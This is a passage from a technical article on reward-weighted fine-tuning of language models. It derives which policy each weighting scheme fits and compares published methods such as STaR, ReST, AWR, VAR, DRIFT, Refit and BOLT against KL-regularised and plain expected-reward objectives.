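The matching law derives weights from a reward, but a reward can also be derived from any positive weights w. Because w = exp((β · log w)/β), the policy induced by w and any sampler q is the Boltzmann target for the reference q and the reward β · log w, so it is optimal for some KL-regularised problem. Zhang deliberately uses the sampler as the reference, since a system that trains on slightly old samples has to store the sampler's probabilities anyway.

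If the intended reference is π_ref, the implied reward is β · log(q · w/π_ref). For the uncorrected sampler, this is r + β · log(q/π_ref), the intended reward plus a bonus for whatever the sampler produces more often than the reference. In the example, the implied rewards of A, B and C are −0.35, 0.5 and 1.69 instead of the intended 0, 0.5 and 1. For ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's samples, the implied reward is the bonus alone.

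This calculation shows which reward a pipeline effectively optimizes. For example, suppose that A, B and C are single tokens. Sampling from the reference at temperature T = 0.7 adds β · (1/T − 1) · log π_ref to the reward, up to a constant. This term favours completions that are already likely under the reference. At β = 0.5 it favours A over C by 0.38, so the effective advantage of C, the best completion, over A falls from 1 to 0.62. Using raw rewards as weights replaces r with β · log r. This shrinks the advantage of C over B from 0.5 to 0.35 and makes the effective reward of A minus infinity, so no finite reward makes the fitted policy optimal with π_ref as the reference.

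The implied reward can also differ from the verifier's reward in a way that affects output diversity. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) study a method in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a correct solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. They prove that, with a KL penalty towards the base model, the optimum is proportional to the base policy times exp(m/(1+β)), where m is the average increase in a completion's log-probability when a correct solution is added to the prompt.

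That is a Boltzmann target, but m replaces the verifier's reward. The usual target preserves the odds between two equally correct completions. With m, their values generally differ, so the completion that more closely resembles the typical demonstration becomes more likely relative to the other. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested a toy problem with 100 actions, in which two separate groups of 25 earned the same reward. They found that GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation collapsed onto one of them at every penalty strength they tried.

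The weights also do not determine β. Weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 equal exp(r/β) for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 at β = 0.5, but also for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1. A paper's claim that its weighted loss is optimal for a KL-regularised objective can therefore be tested only if the paper specifies the reward, the reference policy and β. If it derives them from its own sampler and weights, the claim is true by construction. To make the claim testable, the paper must fix all three beforehand, using the verifier for the reward, the starting model for the reference and a set temperature for β.

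### Plain expected reward

The value identity does not apply to the plain objective, which has no reference policy and no β. In the example, the best policy under the plain objective always writes C. But if the sampler sometimes writes A or B and their weights are above zero, the induced policy also sometimes writes them, and its expected reward stays below 1.

To reach the optimum, the trainer must give zero weight to everything except the best completions. Deleting the failures does this with a 0/1 verifier, but weighting by the reward is not enough when rewards are graded. The raw-reward policy in the table gets an average reward of 0.70 because B still has 60% of the probability.

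With a small enough β, exponential weights bring the fitted policy arbitrarily close to the plain optimum. Shu and colleagues show that as β approaches zero, the Boltzmann target approaches the reference policy restricted to its highest-reward completions. Fine-tuning on data filtered to keep only those completions fits the same policy. In the example, C reaches a probability of 99% when β is about 0.088, where one copy of C weighs as much as 90,000 copies of A.

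If the reference policy sometimes produces completions with less than the highest reward, no weighting can fit a policy that is optimal for both expected reward alone and KL-regularised reward. For any β above zero, the KL-regularised optimum still gives some of those completions positive probability, so it doesn't maximise expected reward.

### Models that cannot represent the target

So far, we have assumed that the model can match π* on every prompt. If it can't, the direction of the KL divergence matters. Weighted fine-tuning with the matching weights minimises the forward KL, D(π*‖π), but in the value identity, a policy's shortfall from the optimum depends on the reverse KL, D(π‖π*). Both are zero at π*, so a model that can represent π* minimises both by matching it. For other models, the two divergences generally have different minimisers.

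Suppose a model cannot distinguish two prompts, and its reference policy uses a full calculation half the time and a shortcut half the time. On the first prompt, the full calculation earns a reward of 1 and the shortcut earns 0. On the second, the shortcut earns 1 and the full calculation earns 0.8, because the grader deducts 0.2 for length. At β = 0.1, the Boltzmann target uses the full calculation with probability 0.99995 on the first prompt and 0.12 on the second.

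Weighted fine-tuning, with the weights scaled to a mean of 1 on each prompt, averages the two targets and uses the full calculation 56% of the time. KL-regularised reinforcement learning averages the rewards instead. The average reward is 0.9 for the full calculation and 0.5 for the shortcut, so the best shared policy uses the full calculation 98% of the time. Its average reward is 0.89, compared with 0.72 for weighted fine-tuning and 0.70 for the untrained reference. Weighted fine-tuning therefore improves on the reference by only 0.02, even with the right target on each prompt, unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

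The second prompt causes the trouble. At this temperature, a reward difference of 0.2 gives the shortcut a probability of 88%, and the forward KL penalises the model heavily for making the shortcut improbable there, regardless of how little reward is at stake. The least-squares method of Zhang has the same target but measures error differently again, as the average squared log-ratio between the policy and the target. With samples from the reference, it would fit a policy that uses the full calculation 99% of the time here. This is closer to the reinforcement-learning answer, though that is not guaranteed in general.

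Shu and colleagues give a family of examples in which the forward KL is small but the reverse KL is large. The model gives some completion a probability of δ, and the target gives it exp(−1/δ²). At δ = 0.1, the forward KL is 0.11 and the reverse KL is 9.7. At δ = 0.01, the forward KL falls to 0.01 and the reverse KL rises to 100. The model therefore occasionally produces a completion that the target almost never produces, but this barely raises the weighted loss because such completions almost never appear among the samples with any weight.

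Shu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for models already close to the target. If the ratio π*/π is within 10% of 1 for every completion, the loss in J is at most 1.14 · β times the forward KL. If the ratio is only within 50% of 1, the factor rises to 11. The guarantee is hard to use at realistic temperatures. With rewards between 0 and 1, their simplest sufficient condition requires β to be above 1.44 even for a policy that has not moved from the reference. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that J is high. A trainer can estimate J directly, without further training, by sampling new completions from the fitted model and averaging r − β · log(π/π_ref).

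### Weights on individual tokens

Some methods weight each token separately. To see when this leads to the same target, let h be the prompt together with the tokens so far, and let G(h) be the average of exp(r/β) over the completions that the reference policy writes from there. Adding up the target's probability over all completions that begin with h, as *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) does, gives the target's probability for the next token a:

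π*(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · G(ha)/G(h).

For a 0/1 reward, G(h) = 1 + s(h) · (exp(1/β) − 1), where s(h) is the reference policy's chance of finishing correctly from h. The right adjustment to a token therefore depends on how often its possible continuations succeed, not just on whether one stored completion passed.

Shu and colleagues turn this into a condition on the weights. A token-weighted loss equals the loss with whole-completion weights if and only if each token's weight is the average completion weight over all samples that share the same prefix and token. Suppose A is a single token, while B and C share their first token and differ in the second. The completion weights, scaled to a mean of 1, are 0.46 for A, 1.26 for B and 3.43 for C. Three quarters of the reference samples that begin with the shared token are B and one quarter are C, so the correct weight for that token is 0.75 · 1.26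 + 0.25 · 3.43 = 1.80. Copying each completion's weight onto all its tokens meets the condition because the shared token's weights average 1.80 over the file. Multiplying all the weights at one prefix by the same constant makes the losses unequal but doesn't change the target at that prefix, as with the factor on each prompt.

A natural alternative is to weight each token by exp(Q/β), where Q is the average reward that the sampler earns after writing it. Fan proves that these weights fit the optimum of a stepwise objective, which takes the value of each token as given rather than optimising the whole completion. Zhang notes that the resulting token targets multiply to the Boltzmann target only in the special case where the normalising constants accumulated along the way are the same for every completion.

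The difference can be large when a token starts a difficult but promising approach. Suppose the reference is equally likely to choose an easy approach, which always earns a reward of 0.5, or a hard one, which earns 1 if the next step is right and 0 otherwise. The reference gets that step right 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the average of exp(r/β) is 148 for the easy approach and 221 for the hard one, so the Boltzmann target chooses the hard approach 60% of the time. The average reward of the hard approach is 0.01, so a policy fitted with weights of exp(Q/β) chooses it less than 1% of the time. That policy has a J of 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the optimum. Its first-token weights are based on the reference's 1% success rate at the later step, but training raises that rate to more than 99%.

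Zhang shows that replacing Q with β · log G(ha) removes the discrepancy. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) argues that the log-ratio of π* to π_ref at each token is a well-defined measure of that token's contribution, but the final verdict on a completion does not determine how to divide the reward among its tokens. That division requires G at every prefix, and the final verdict provides only one noisy sample of G.

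Even whole-completion weights can fail when the transcript contains text that the model did not choose, such as a tool's output. Zhang points out that reweighting whole transcripts also reweights outcomes beyond the policy's control. Suppose we replace the hard approach above with a gamble that earns a reward of 1 if a tool returns a useful result, which happens at random 10% of the time. The gamble's expected reward is 0.1, while the safe approach still earns 0.5. At β = 0.1, the average of exp(r/β) for the gamble is about 2,200, so weighting transcripts by exp(r/β) and training on the model's own tokens produces a policy that gambles 94% of the time. The true optimum, which keeps the tool's odds fixed, gambles 2% of the time. Averaging the exponentials was right for the hard approach because training could improve the later step, but training cannot change how often the tool returns a useful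 result.

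## Which policies published weighting schemes fit

Shu and colleagues apply the matching law to seven weighted-likelihood methods and find that only their own, BOLT, fits the Boltzmann target. BOLT samples completions from the reference policy, weights each one by exp(r/β) divided by an estimate of Z(x), and fine-tunes on the weighted completions. Their verdicts are mostly right, but they judge every method against the KL-regularised objective, and some of the other methods were designed for a different objective. The original derivations show which objective each method was designed for and whether it fits that objective's optimum.

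### Filters

The simplest weights are 1 for completions worth keeping and 0 for the rest. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then fine-tunes it on the solutions that reach the right answer. ReST (Gulcehre et al., 2023) keeps samples whose graded reward exceeds a threshold. The STaR paper presents filtering as an approximation to a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward, and the ReST paper presents it as offline reinforcement learning on batches that the model periodically regenerates. Shu and colleagues describe the induced policy in both cases as the sampler restricted to the completions that pass the filter. This policy is faithful to plain expected reward if only the best completions pass, but not to the KL-regularised objective.

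STaR also has a step that complicates this reading. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) notes that STaR learns from corrected failures as well as successes. When the model gets a problem wrong, it is given the right answer and writes a new solution that reaches it. Training then omits the hint. The sampler is therefore a mixture of the unaided model and the model given the answer. This supplies data for problems the model never solves alone, but some of the solutions may be ones it would hardly ever write without the hint.

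### Exponential weights on other samplers

Advantage-weighted regression comes from the control of simulated robots and animated characters, where a policy chooses an action in each state. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed it from an older method, reward-weighted regression. Each round adds the current policy's trajectories to a buffer that also holds those of earlier policies. A regression on the buffer estimates V(s), the average return from state s. A second regression fits the policy by weighted likelihood, with weights exp((R − V(s))/β), where R is the return that followed the action and R − V(s) estimates the advantage.

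The induced policy is proportional to μ · exp((R − V)/β), where μ is the mixture of past policies that filled the buffer. Peng and colleagues derive the same target. Their objective, unlike the one with a fixed reference, is to maximise improvement over μ subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the new policy to μ. Their method therefore keeps the policy close to its own past behaviour, which changes from round to round.

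The three-completion example shows the drift. If the buffer holds only samples from the reference policy and β = 0.5, the first round fits π*, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for A, B and C. If an equal number of samples from this new policy is then added to the buffer, the second round fits probabilities of 0.15, 0.31 and 0.55. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to the original reference.

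Subtracting V(s) leaves each state's target unchanged, like any baseline inside the exponential. Peng and colleagues still found the subtraction crucial in their experiments, where a single network had to fit every state. They also cap the weights to prevent exploding gradients, and this does change the target. In the example, capping the weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 at 3 would reduce C's share from 0.34 to 0.17.

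VAR (variational alignment with re-weighting) applies weights derived for reference samples to samples from other sources. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) aim for the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, with a learned reward model in place of a verifier. Their derivation assumes reference samples and gives the weight exp(r/β)/Z(x), as the matching law requires. But they train on two fixed datasets: OffsetBias, a preference dataset of about 8,500 examples, and UltraFeedback, which contains several language models' answers to the same prompts. If q_D is the distribution behind the data, the induced policy is proportional to q_D · exp(r/β), because the weights omit the correction π_ref/q_D.

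Shu and colleagues also object to VAR's learned reward, since they study verifiers. This objection is weaker, because a KL-regularised objective still has a Boltzmann target when the reward is learned, and VAR would fit that target if its samples came from the reference policy.

In the derivation, the weights are meant to move probability between completions of the same prompt. They could not do this in the UltraFeedback experiments, because Du and colleagues trained on only the highest-scored response to each of 10,000 prompts. The target for each prompt is that response, whatever its reward, and the weight only sets how much the prompt counts.

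Another problem is that the paper estimates Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) · π_ref over the responses in a small batch, most of which answer other prompts. The factor π_ref would be right if the responses were drawn uniformly from all possible texts, as the paper assumes at this step, but it is wrong for responses drawn from the reference. In the formula as written, if a response's own term dominates the sum, exp(r/β) cancels and the weight no longer depends on the reward. It is then approximately the batch size divided by π_ref(y|x).

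Elsewhere, Du and colleagues give the weight as proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), which again suits completions drawn uniformly. In the three-completion example, training with these weights on samples from the reference policy would fit probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, close to the reference's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does sample from the reference policy. (Yao Shu co-authored both this paper and the one on BOLT.) DRIFT trains a model to correct its mistakes. The model answers a question, receives a fixed message if the answer is wrong and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The return R is higher when the model succeeds earlier, and is reduced when it repeats an answer. Weighting whole conversations by exp(R/β)/Z would fit the Boltzmann target.

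But Mu and colleagues store only the last turn of each conversation, because the earlier turns of a successful conversation are wrong answers and they did not want to give those answers a large weight. They call this an approximation to the full objective. A conversation that ends before the final permitted turn must end with a correct answer, so for turns before the final permitted one, the file contains only correct answers, and answers that follow the same history have equal weights. DRIFT therefore fits a filtered reference policy at every turn except the final permitted turn, where successes and failures get different exponential weights.

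Suppose there are two turns and the reference is right half the time on each. Success earns 1 on the first turn and 0.9 on the second, there is no repetition penalty, and β = 0.5. The Boltzmann target is right on the first turn 68% of the time, but fitting the stored data gives a policy that is always right on the first turn. That policy maximises plain expected return, so the approximation changes the reinforcement-learning objective from the one the Boltzmann target maximises to plain expected return.

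### Raw rewards and the shift test

Refit (Mukherjee and colleagues) weights each logged conversation by its reward, so the policy it fits is proportional to π_0 · r, where π_0 is the policy that produced the logs and r is the reward. Shu and colleagues correctly mark Refit as unfaithful to the KL-regularised objective, but Mukherjee and colleagues aim to maximise expected reward with no KL penalty.

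They justify the weights with a lower bound. Expected reward under a policy π equals the average of r · u over the logs, where u = π/π_0. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u, nonnegative rewards give

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y) ≥ Σ_y π_0(y|x) · r(x,y) · [1 + log(π(y|x)/π_0(y|x))].

The right-hand side is the reward-weighted log-likelihood plus terms that training cannot change. The two sides are equal when π = π_0, so any policy that raises the bound above its starting value also has a higher expected reward than the logging policy.

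This guarantees an improvement but not an optimum. In the three-completion example, with logs from the reference policy, the bound and the expected reward both start at 0.25. Refit's induced policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, raises the bound to 0.49 and the expected reward to 0.70. The policy that always writes C has an expected reward of 1, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives no probability to B, which appears in the logs with a positive reward. Maximising the bound therefore rules out this policy, even though it is the one Refit is meant to find.

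Adding a constant to every reward reveals the same problem without reference to β. Because a policy's probabilities sum to 1, this shift adds the same constant to every policy's score, so the ranking of policies stays the same with or without the KL penalty. A weighting scheme that fits an optimal policy for either objective, whatever the rewards, must therefore fit the same policy or another optimal one after the shift.

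The table shows the fitted probability of the better of two completions that the sampler produces equally often. The exponential weights use β = 1.

| Weights | Rewards 0 and 1 | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards 99 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r/β) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| raw reward | 1 | 0.67 | 0.503 |
| keep r ≥ 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy that exponential weights fit, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. It does change the policy that raw-reward weights fit. For example, if two completions are sampled equally often and have rewards of 1 and 2, always writing the better one maximizes expected reward, but the fitted policy writes it only two thirds of the time. Adding a constant can also change the policy fitted with a fixed-threshold filter, but not if the threshold moves with the rewards.

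Du and colleagues use an example with rewards of 99 and 100 to argue for exponential weights over A-LoL, an earlier offline method. But A-LoL subtracts an estimate of the average reward, which removes most of the large constant the two rewards share. The example applies better to methods like Refit.

Doubling the rewards leaves the policy fitted with raw-reward weights unchanged, since only the ratio of the weights matters. It does change the KL-regularised optimum, which moves from 0.73 to 0.88 when the rewards change from 0 and 1 to 0 and 2. Adding a constant to every reward changes the policy fitted with raw-reward weights but not the KL-regularised optimum.

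The induced policy is sensitive to the constant because adding c to every weight adds c times the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the logs, which pulls the model towards the logging policy. The induced policy's expected reward exceeds that of the logs by the reward's variance divided by its mean, both measured on the logs. In the three-completion example, that gain is 0.1125/0.25 = 0.45. Adding 1 to every reward cuts it to 0.09, and adding 9 cuts it to 0.01.

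Mukherjee and colleagues consider such a case, with all rewards between 9 and 10. They note that subtracting 9 would make the gradients smaller, and they treat the offset as a source of variance. This is correct in online training. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero, so subtracting a constant changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. On a fixed dataset, the average is zero only while the policy equals the logging policy. After that, subtracting 9 changes the target as well as the noise. Their second method, Swift, subtracts the mean reward for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. This makes some weights negative, so the formula for the induced policy no longer applies.

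The next table collects the results. "Induced policy" omits normalising constants, and Ẑ is an estimate of Z(x).

| Method | Sampler | Weight | Induced policy | Objective in the original derivation | Faithful to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-weighted regression, Peng and colleagues | mixture μ of past policies | exp((R − V)/β), capped | μ · exp(R/β), without the cap | improvement over μ, with limited KL from μ | KL-regularised reward with μ as the reference, without the cap |
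| STaR | model, with and without the answer as a hint | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | sampler restricted to correct answers | 0/1 reward, by an approximate policy gradient | plain expected reward |
| ReST | recent version of the model | 1 above a threshold, otherwise 0 | sampler restricted to samples above the threshold | expected reward, by offline reinforcement learning | plain expected reward, if only the best samples pass |
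| Refit, Mukherjee and colleagues | logging policy π_0 | r | π_0 · r | lower bound on expected reward | plain expected reward, for 0/1 rewards only |
| VAR, Du and colleagues | fixed dataset q_D | exp(r/β)/Ẑ | q_D · exp(r/β) | KL-regularised learned reward with π_ref | KL-regularised learned reward with q_D as the reference |
| DRIFT, Mu and colleagues | π_ref | exp(R/β)/Ẑ, last turn only | π_ref restricted to correct answers, except at the final turn | KL-regularised return with π_ref | plain expected return, where π_ref can succeed on the first turn |
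| BOLT, Shu and colleagues | π_ref | exp(r/β)/Ẑ | π* | KL-regularised reward with π_ref | the same |

### What the experiments with Refit and VAR measured

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Refit and Swift on six question-answering datasets, with 500 three-step conversations generated for each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced three conversations per task at different temperatures, and GPT-4o gave each an overall score, which was rescaled to between 0 and 1 and used as the reward. The baselines used the same logs and included STaR-GATE, which fine-tunes on only the most rewarding conversations, and versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

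In twelve reasoning experiments, half of them with explicit thinking tags, Swift had the highest accuracy in seven. Comparing Refit with STaR-GATE is more informative here because Refit weights examples by raw reward, while STaR-GATE filters them. With thinking tags, Refit averaged 63% accuracy over the six datasets and STaR-GATE averaged 57%. Without them, both averaged 64%. The untrained model averaged 29% with the tags and 35% without. Refit did badly on MathDial, a math tutoring dataset, where it reached 6% without thinking tags and DPO reached 21%.

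However, the reward that supplied the weights was GPT-4o's overall score, not accuracy. The untrained model beat Refit on that score in five of the twelve experiments, though only one of these gaps is clearly larger than the statistical error. On MMLU with thinking tags, accuracy rose from 28% to 71% while GPT-4o's rating of the answers' correctness fell from 6.57 to 6.43 out of 10. This may be because training mainly taught the model to state its final answer in a form that the automatic check accepts. Fine-tuning on all the logs with equal weights might have taught it the same thing, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not include that baseline, so their results do not show how much the reward weights contributed.

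Du and colleagues compared VAR mainly with DPO, on prompts that test whether a model is helpful and harmless. They used the same reward model to compute the weights and to grade the results. Starting from the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 62.1 with VAR, 59.5 with DPO and 37.7 without further training. When both methods started from a fine-tuned version, VAR scored 68.3 and DPO 68.0. VAR's advantage was larger for some other models, and GPT-4 also judged its answers better in most comparisons.

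They also ran GRPO, the online method. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and took 2 hours 54 minutes per epoch, while VAR scored 67.3 and took 42 minutes. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO started from a fine-tuned model and scored 60.3, while VAR started from the pre-trained model and scored 61.5. The Llama comparison is hard to trust. In the same paper, DPO and VAR score 69.0 and 68.5 when they start from a fine-tuned version of that model. GRPO scored more than eight points lower than both, so its run was probably weak. The row for the untrained Llama model in that comparison also repeats the figures given elsewhere for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

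On general benchmarks, VAR raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 61.8 to 68.4, compared with 57.4 for DPO and 62.4 for A-LoL. Most of the gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 29 to 61. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 86 to 74.

These results don't test whether Boltzmann weights on reference samples reproduce reinforcement learning, because VAR's samples did not come from the reference. They do suggest that fine-tuning on good answers from other sources can compete with DPO. It is unclear how much the weights helped, because the score tables don't include unweighted fine-tuning on the same responses. One ablation suggests that the details of the weights mattered little. Estimating Z(x) from separate samples from the reference, instead of from the batch, changed the Qwen average only from 68.4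 to 68.3. Neither paper reports the KL divergence from the reference policy, so we can't tell which trained model scores best on the KL-regularised objective.

### When another target is the better one

Mukherjee and colleagues could argue that their policy doesn't need to match π*, because they wanted better answers and weren't trying to keep the model near a reference. That is fair if the reward is reliable. In the three-completion example, the raw-reward policy gets more reward than π*.

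This kind of defence is even stronger for VAR, because a faithful method has to find good answers among the reference model's own samples, and a small model may rarely write one. The pre-trained Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.9 on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and fine-tuning with VAR on the OffsetBias data raised its score to 57.4. For someone who wants a useful assistant, q_D may be a better starting distribution than π_ref.

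Raw-reward weights are harder to defend when scores are graded. When a reward of zero means failure and all successes count equally, Refit fits a policy that always succeeds. A judge's score has no natural zero. Shifting the scale from 0–10 to 1–11 doesn't change which answers are better, but it changes the policy that Refit fits. If the only goal is to maximize expected reward, keeping only the highest-scoring completions has a better target.

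That argument relies on having unlimited data. STaR-GATE keeps only the most rewarding conversations, so its target should have a higher expected reward than Refit's. But STaR-GATE did no better than Refit on average, and clearly worse with thinking tags. Filtering leaves fewer conversations to learn from, so with three conversations per task, training on all of them may produce a better model even if the target has a lower expected reward.

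## What negative weights, baselines and penalties do to the fitted policy

Methods such as Swift and GRPO give below-average completions a negative weight, so training lowers the probability of those completions instead of ignoring them. The rule that weighted fine-tuning fits q · w does not cover these methods.

### Negative weights on stored samples

Suppose a prompt has one correct and one wrong completion, the sampler writes each half the time, and their weights are 1 and −1. If the model gives the correct one probability p, the loss is

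−0.5 · log p + 0.5 · log(1−p).

The loss is 0 at p = 0.5, −2.3 at p = 0.99 and −4.6 at p = 0.9999, and it falls without limit as p approaches 1. If the wrong completion had a weight of 0 instead, the loss could not go below 0. Both losses favour the same policy, but with the negative weight, the weighted log-likelihood rises at a constant rate of 0.5 with the log-odds of the correct completion, z = log(p/(1−p)), whatever the value of p.

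Online training starts with the same slope, but the slope shrinks as p approaches 1. With rewards of 1 and −1, expected reward is 2p − 1, and its slope in z is 2p(1−p). That is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.02 at p = 0.99, because the model rarely samples the wrong completion by then and so few samples push its probability down. With a fixed file, the wrong completion stays in the training data however improbable it has become, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

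In a real network, this endless push also changes parameters the model needs for its other outputs. Le Roux and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to generate 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then trained on those solutions with rewards of 1 and −1. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs did not state an answer in the required form.

One remedy is to shrink the weight of a negative example as the model becomes less likely to produce it. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) does this by multiplying the weight by a probability ratio. Le Roux and colleagues do the same with the ratio π/q, capped at 1, where π is the completion's probability under the model and q its probability under the sampler. They leave positive examples at full weight. Once a wrong completion is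 less likely under the model than under the sampler, the total weight across its samples is proportional to π, as in online training.

With rewards of 1 and −1, this method and training on only the correct samples have the same target, which is the sampler restricted to correct completions. That policy maximises the likelihood of the correct samples and gives the wrong ones zero probability, so it is the best policy for both parts of the objective. Le Roux and colleagues still got clearly higher accuracy from training on all the examples than from training on the correct ones alone. Since the target is the same, the gain must come from how closely a real model approaches it or how well the model generalises to new problems.

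### Baselines on fresh and stored samples

As with the reward offsets in Refit, subtracting a baseline b changes the target on stored samples but not the expected gradient on fresh ones. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives a short proof for fresh samples and credits the result to Williams. The baseline contributes −b times

Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = 0,

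where the last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1.

On stored samples, q replaces the first π in the sum, so the sum is generally not zero. A negative baseline then pulls the model towards the sampler, and a positive one pushes it away.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out which policy results. They assume that the model has a separate adjustable score for each completion. If the baseline V is below the sampler's mean reward r̄, gradient ascent converges to

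π(y) = max(0, q(y) · (r(y) − V) − c) / (r̄ − V),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. If no weight is negative, c is 0 and this is the usual induced policy.

For example, suppose the sampler produces a wrong answer with probability 0.5, a common correct solution with probability 0.4 and a rare correct solution with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong answer, so the mean reward is 0.5.

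| Baseline | Wrong | Common correct | Rare correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rare solution earns the same reward as the common one, but it disappears once the baseline exceeds about 0.29. When an update pushes the wrong answer down, the other scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the common solution gains more than the rare one. In online training, this effect fades as the policy stops producing wrong answers, but it continues when training on a fixed dataset.

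On stored data, the fitted policy changes abruptly when the baseline reaches the mean reward, the usual baseline in online training. At that value the limiting policy generally keeps a single completion, and above it the policy can end up worse than the sampler. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition problems, using eight solutions per problem from a copy of the model that they refreshed every 250 steps. All seven runs with the mean as the baseline collapsed. With rewards of 1 and −1, lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable.

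Arnal and colleagues conclude that training on another policy's samples should rely more on successes than on failures. Le Roux and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since their model's accuracy peaked when correct examples had only 10–20% of the total weight. The results probably differ because the negative weights used by Le Roux and colleagues fade as the model changes, while those used by Arnal and colleagues do not.

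### A squared penalty and the Lambert target

Another way to limit negative weights is to penalise movement away from the policy that wrote the samples. Sakhi and colleagues analyse an objective in which an older copy of the model, q, is both the sampler and the reference. Each stored completion contributes

A · log π − (β/2) · (log(π/q))²,

where A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline. If A is negative, the first term still grows without limit as π approaches zero, but the squared penalty grows faster. Up to a constant, the expression equals −(1/(2β)) · (β · log(π/q) − A)². This is the least-squares loss that Zhang uses to fit the Boltzmann target, except that A can use any baseline.

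To find the best policy, write ρ = π/q for the factor by which training multiplies a completion's probability. The problem is to maximise

Σ_y q · [A · log ρ − (β/2) · (log ρ)²]

subject to Σ_y q · ρ = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier βτ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives

A/ρ − β · (log ρ)/ρ − βτ = 0,

and multiplying by ρ/β gives

log ρ + τρ = A/β.

For positive τ, the solution is ρ = W(τ · exp(A/β))/τ, where W is the Lambert W function, defined by W(z) · exp(W(z)) = z.

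The trainer does not choose τ directly. Averaging the condition over the old policy, and using Σ q · ρ = 1, gives

τ = Ā/β + D(q‖π),

where Ā is the mean advantage. The baseline therefore affects τ, and τ affects the shape of the target. Comparing two completions of the same prompt shows how:

log(ρ₁/ρ₂) = (A₁ − A₂)/β − τ · (ρ₁ − ρ₂).

The Boltzmann target has only the first term on the right, from which the baseline cancels.

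- **If τ is zero**, the target is the Boltzmann policy with q as the reference. A completion with A/β = 3 becomes about 20 times as likely. This case requires exp(A/β) to average exactly 1 over the old policy, so a small error in the baseline leads to one of the other cases.
- **If τ is positive**, the target favours good completions less strongly. At τ = 1, a completion with A/β = 3 becomes only about 2.2 times as likely. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, because the policy commits less to a few samples that happened to score well.
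- **If τ is negative**, the target favours good completions more strongly. At τ = −0.01, the factor for A/β = 3 is 26, and at τ = −0.02 the equation has no solution. Close to that limit, a small error in the advantage changes the target a great deal.

The table applies this to the earlier example with old-policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and β = 0.5.

| Baseline | τ | Fitted policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward |
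|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.23, 0.34, 0.43 | 0.60 |
| β · log Z = 0.384 | 0 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.53 |
| mean reward, 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33, 0.39, 0.28 | 0.47 |
| mean reward minus β, −0.25 | 1.05 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.37 |

The rewards, samples and β are the same in every row. Only the second row is faithful to the KL-regularised objective.

Moonshot popularised the version in the third row with its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived its Lambert target before Sakhi and colleagues did, and proved that this target maximises expected reward minus β · D(π‖q) minus a further penalty, (βτ/2) · Σ q · (ρ − 1)². The sum in this penalty is the χ² divergence, which grows faster than the KL divergence when ρ is large.

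The extra penalty can matter a lot on hard prompts. If the old policy passes 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the Boltzmann target passes 99.96% of the time, but the target with the mean baseline passes only 75%. Since τ depends on the rewards and on the solution, the objective for which the method is optimal changes from prompt to prompt, and the trainer cannot state it in full in advance.

### Why OAPL and A*-PO use two temperatures

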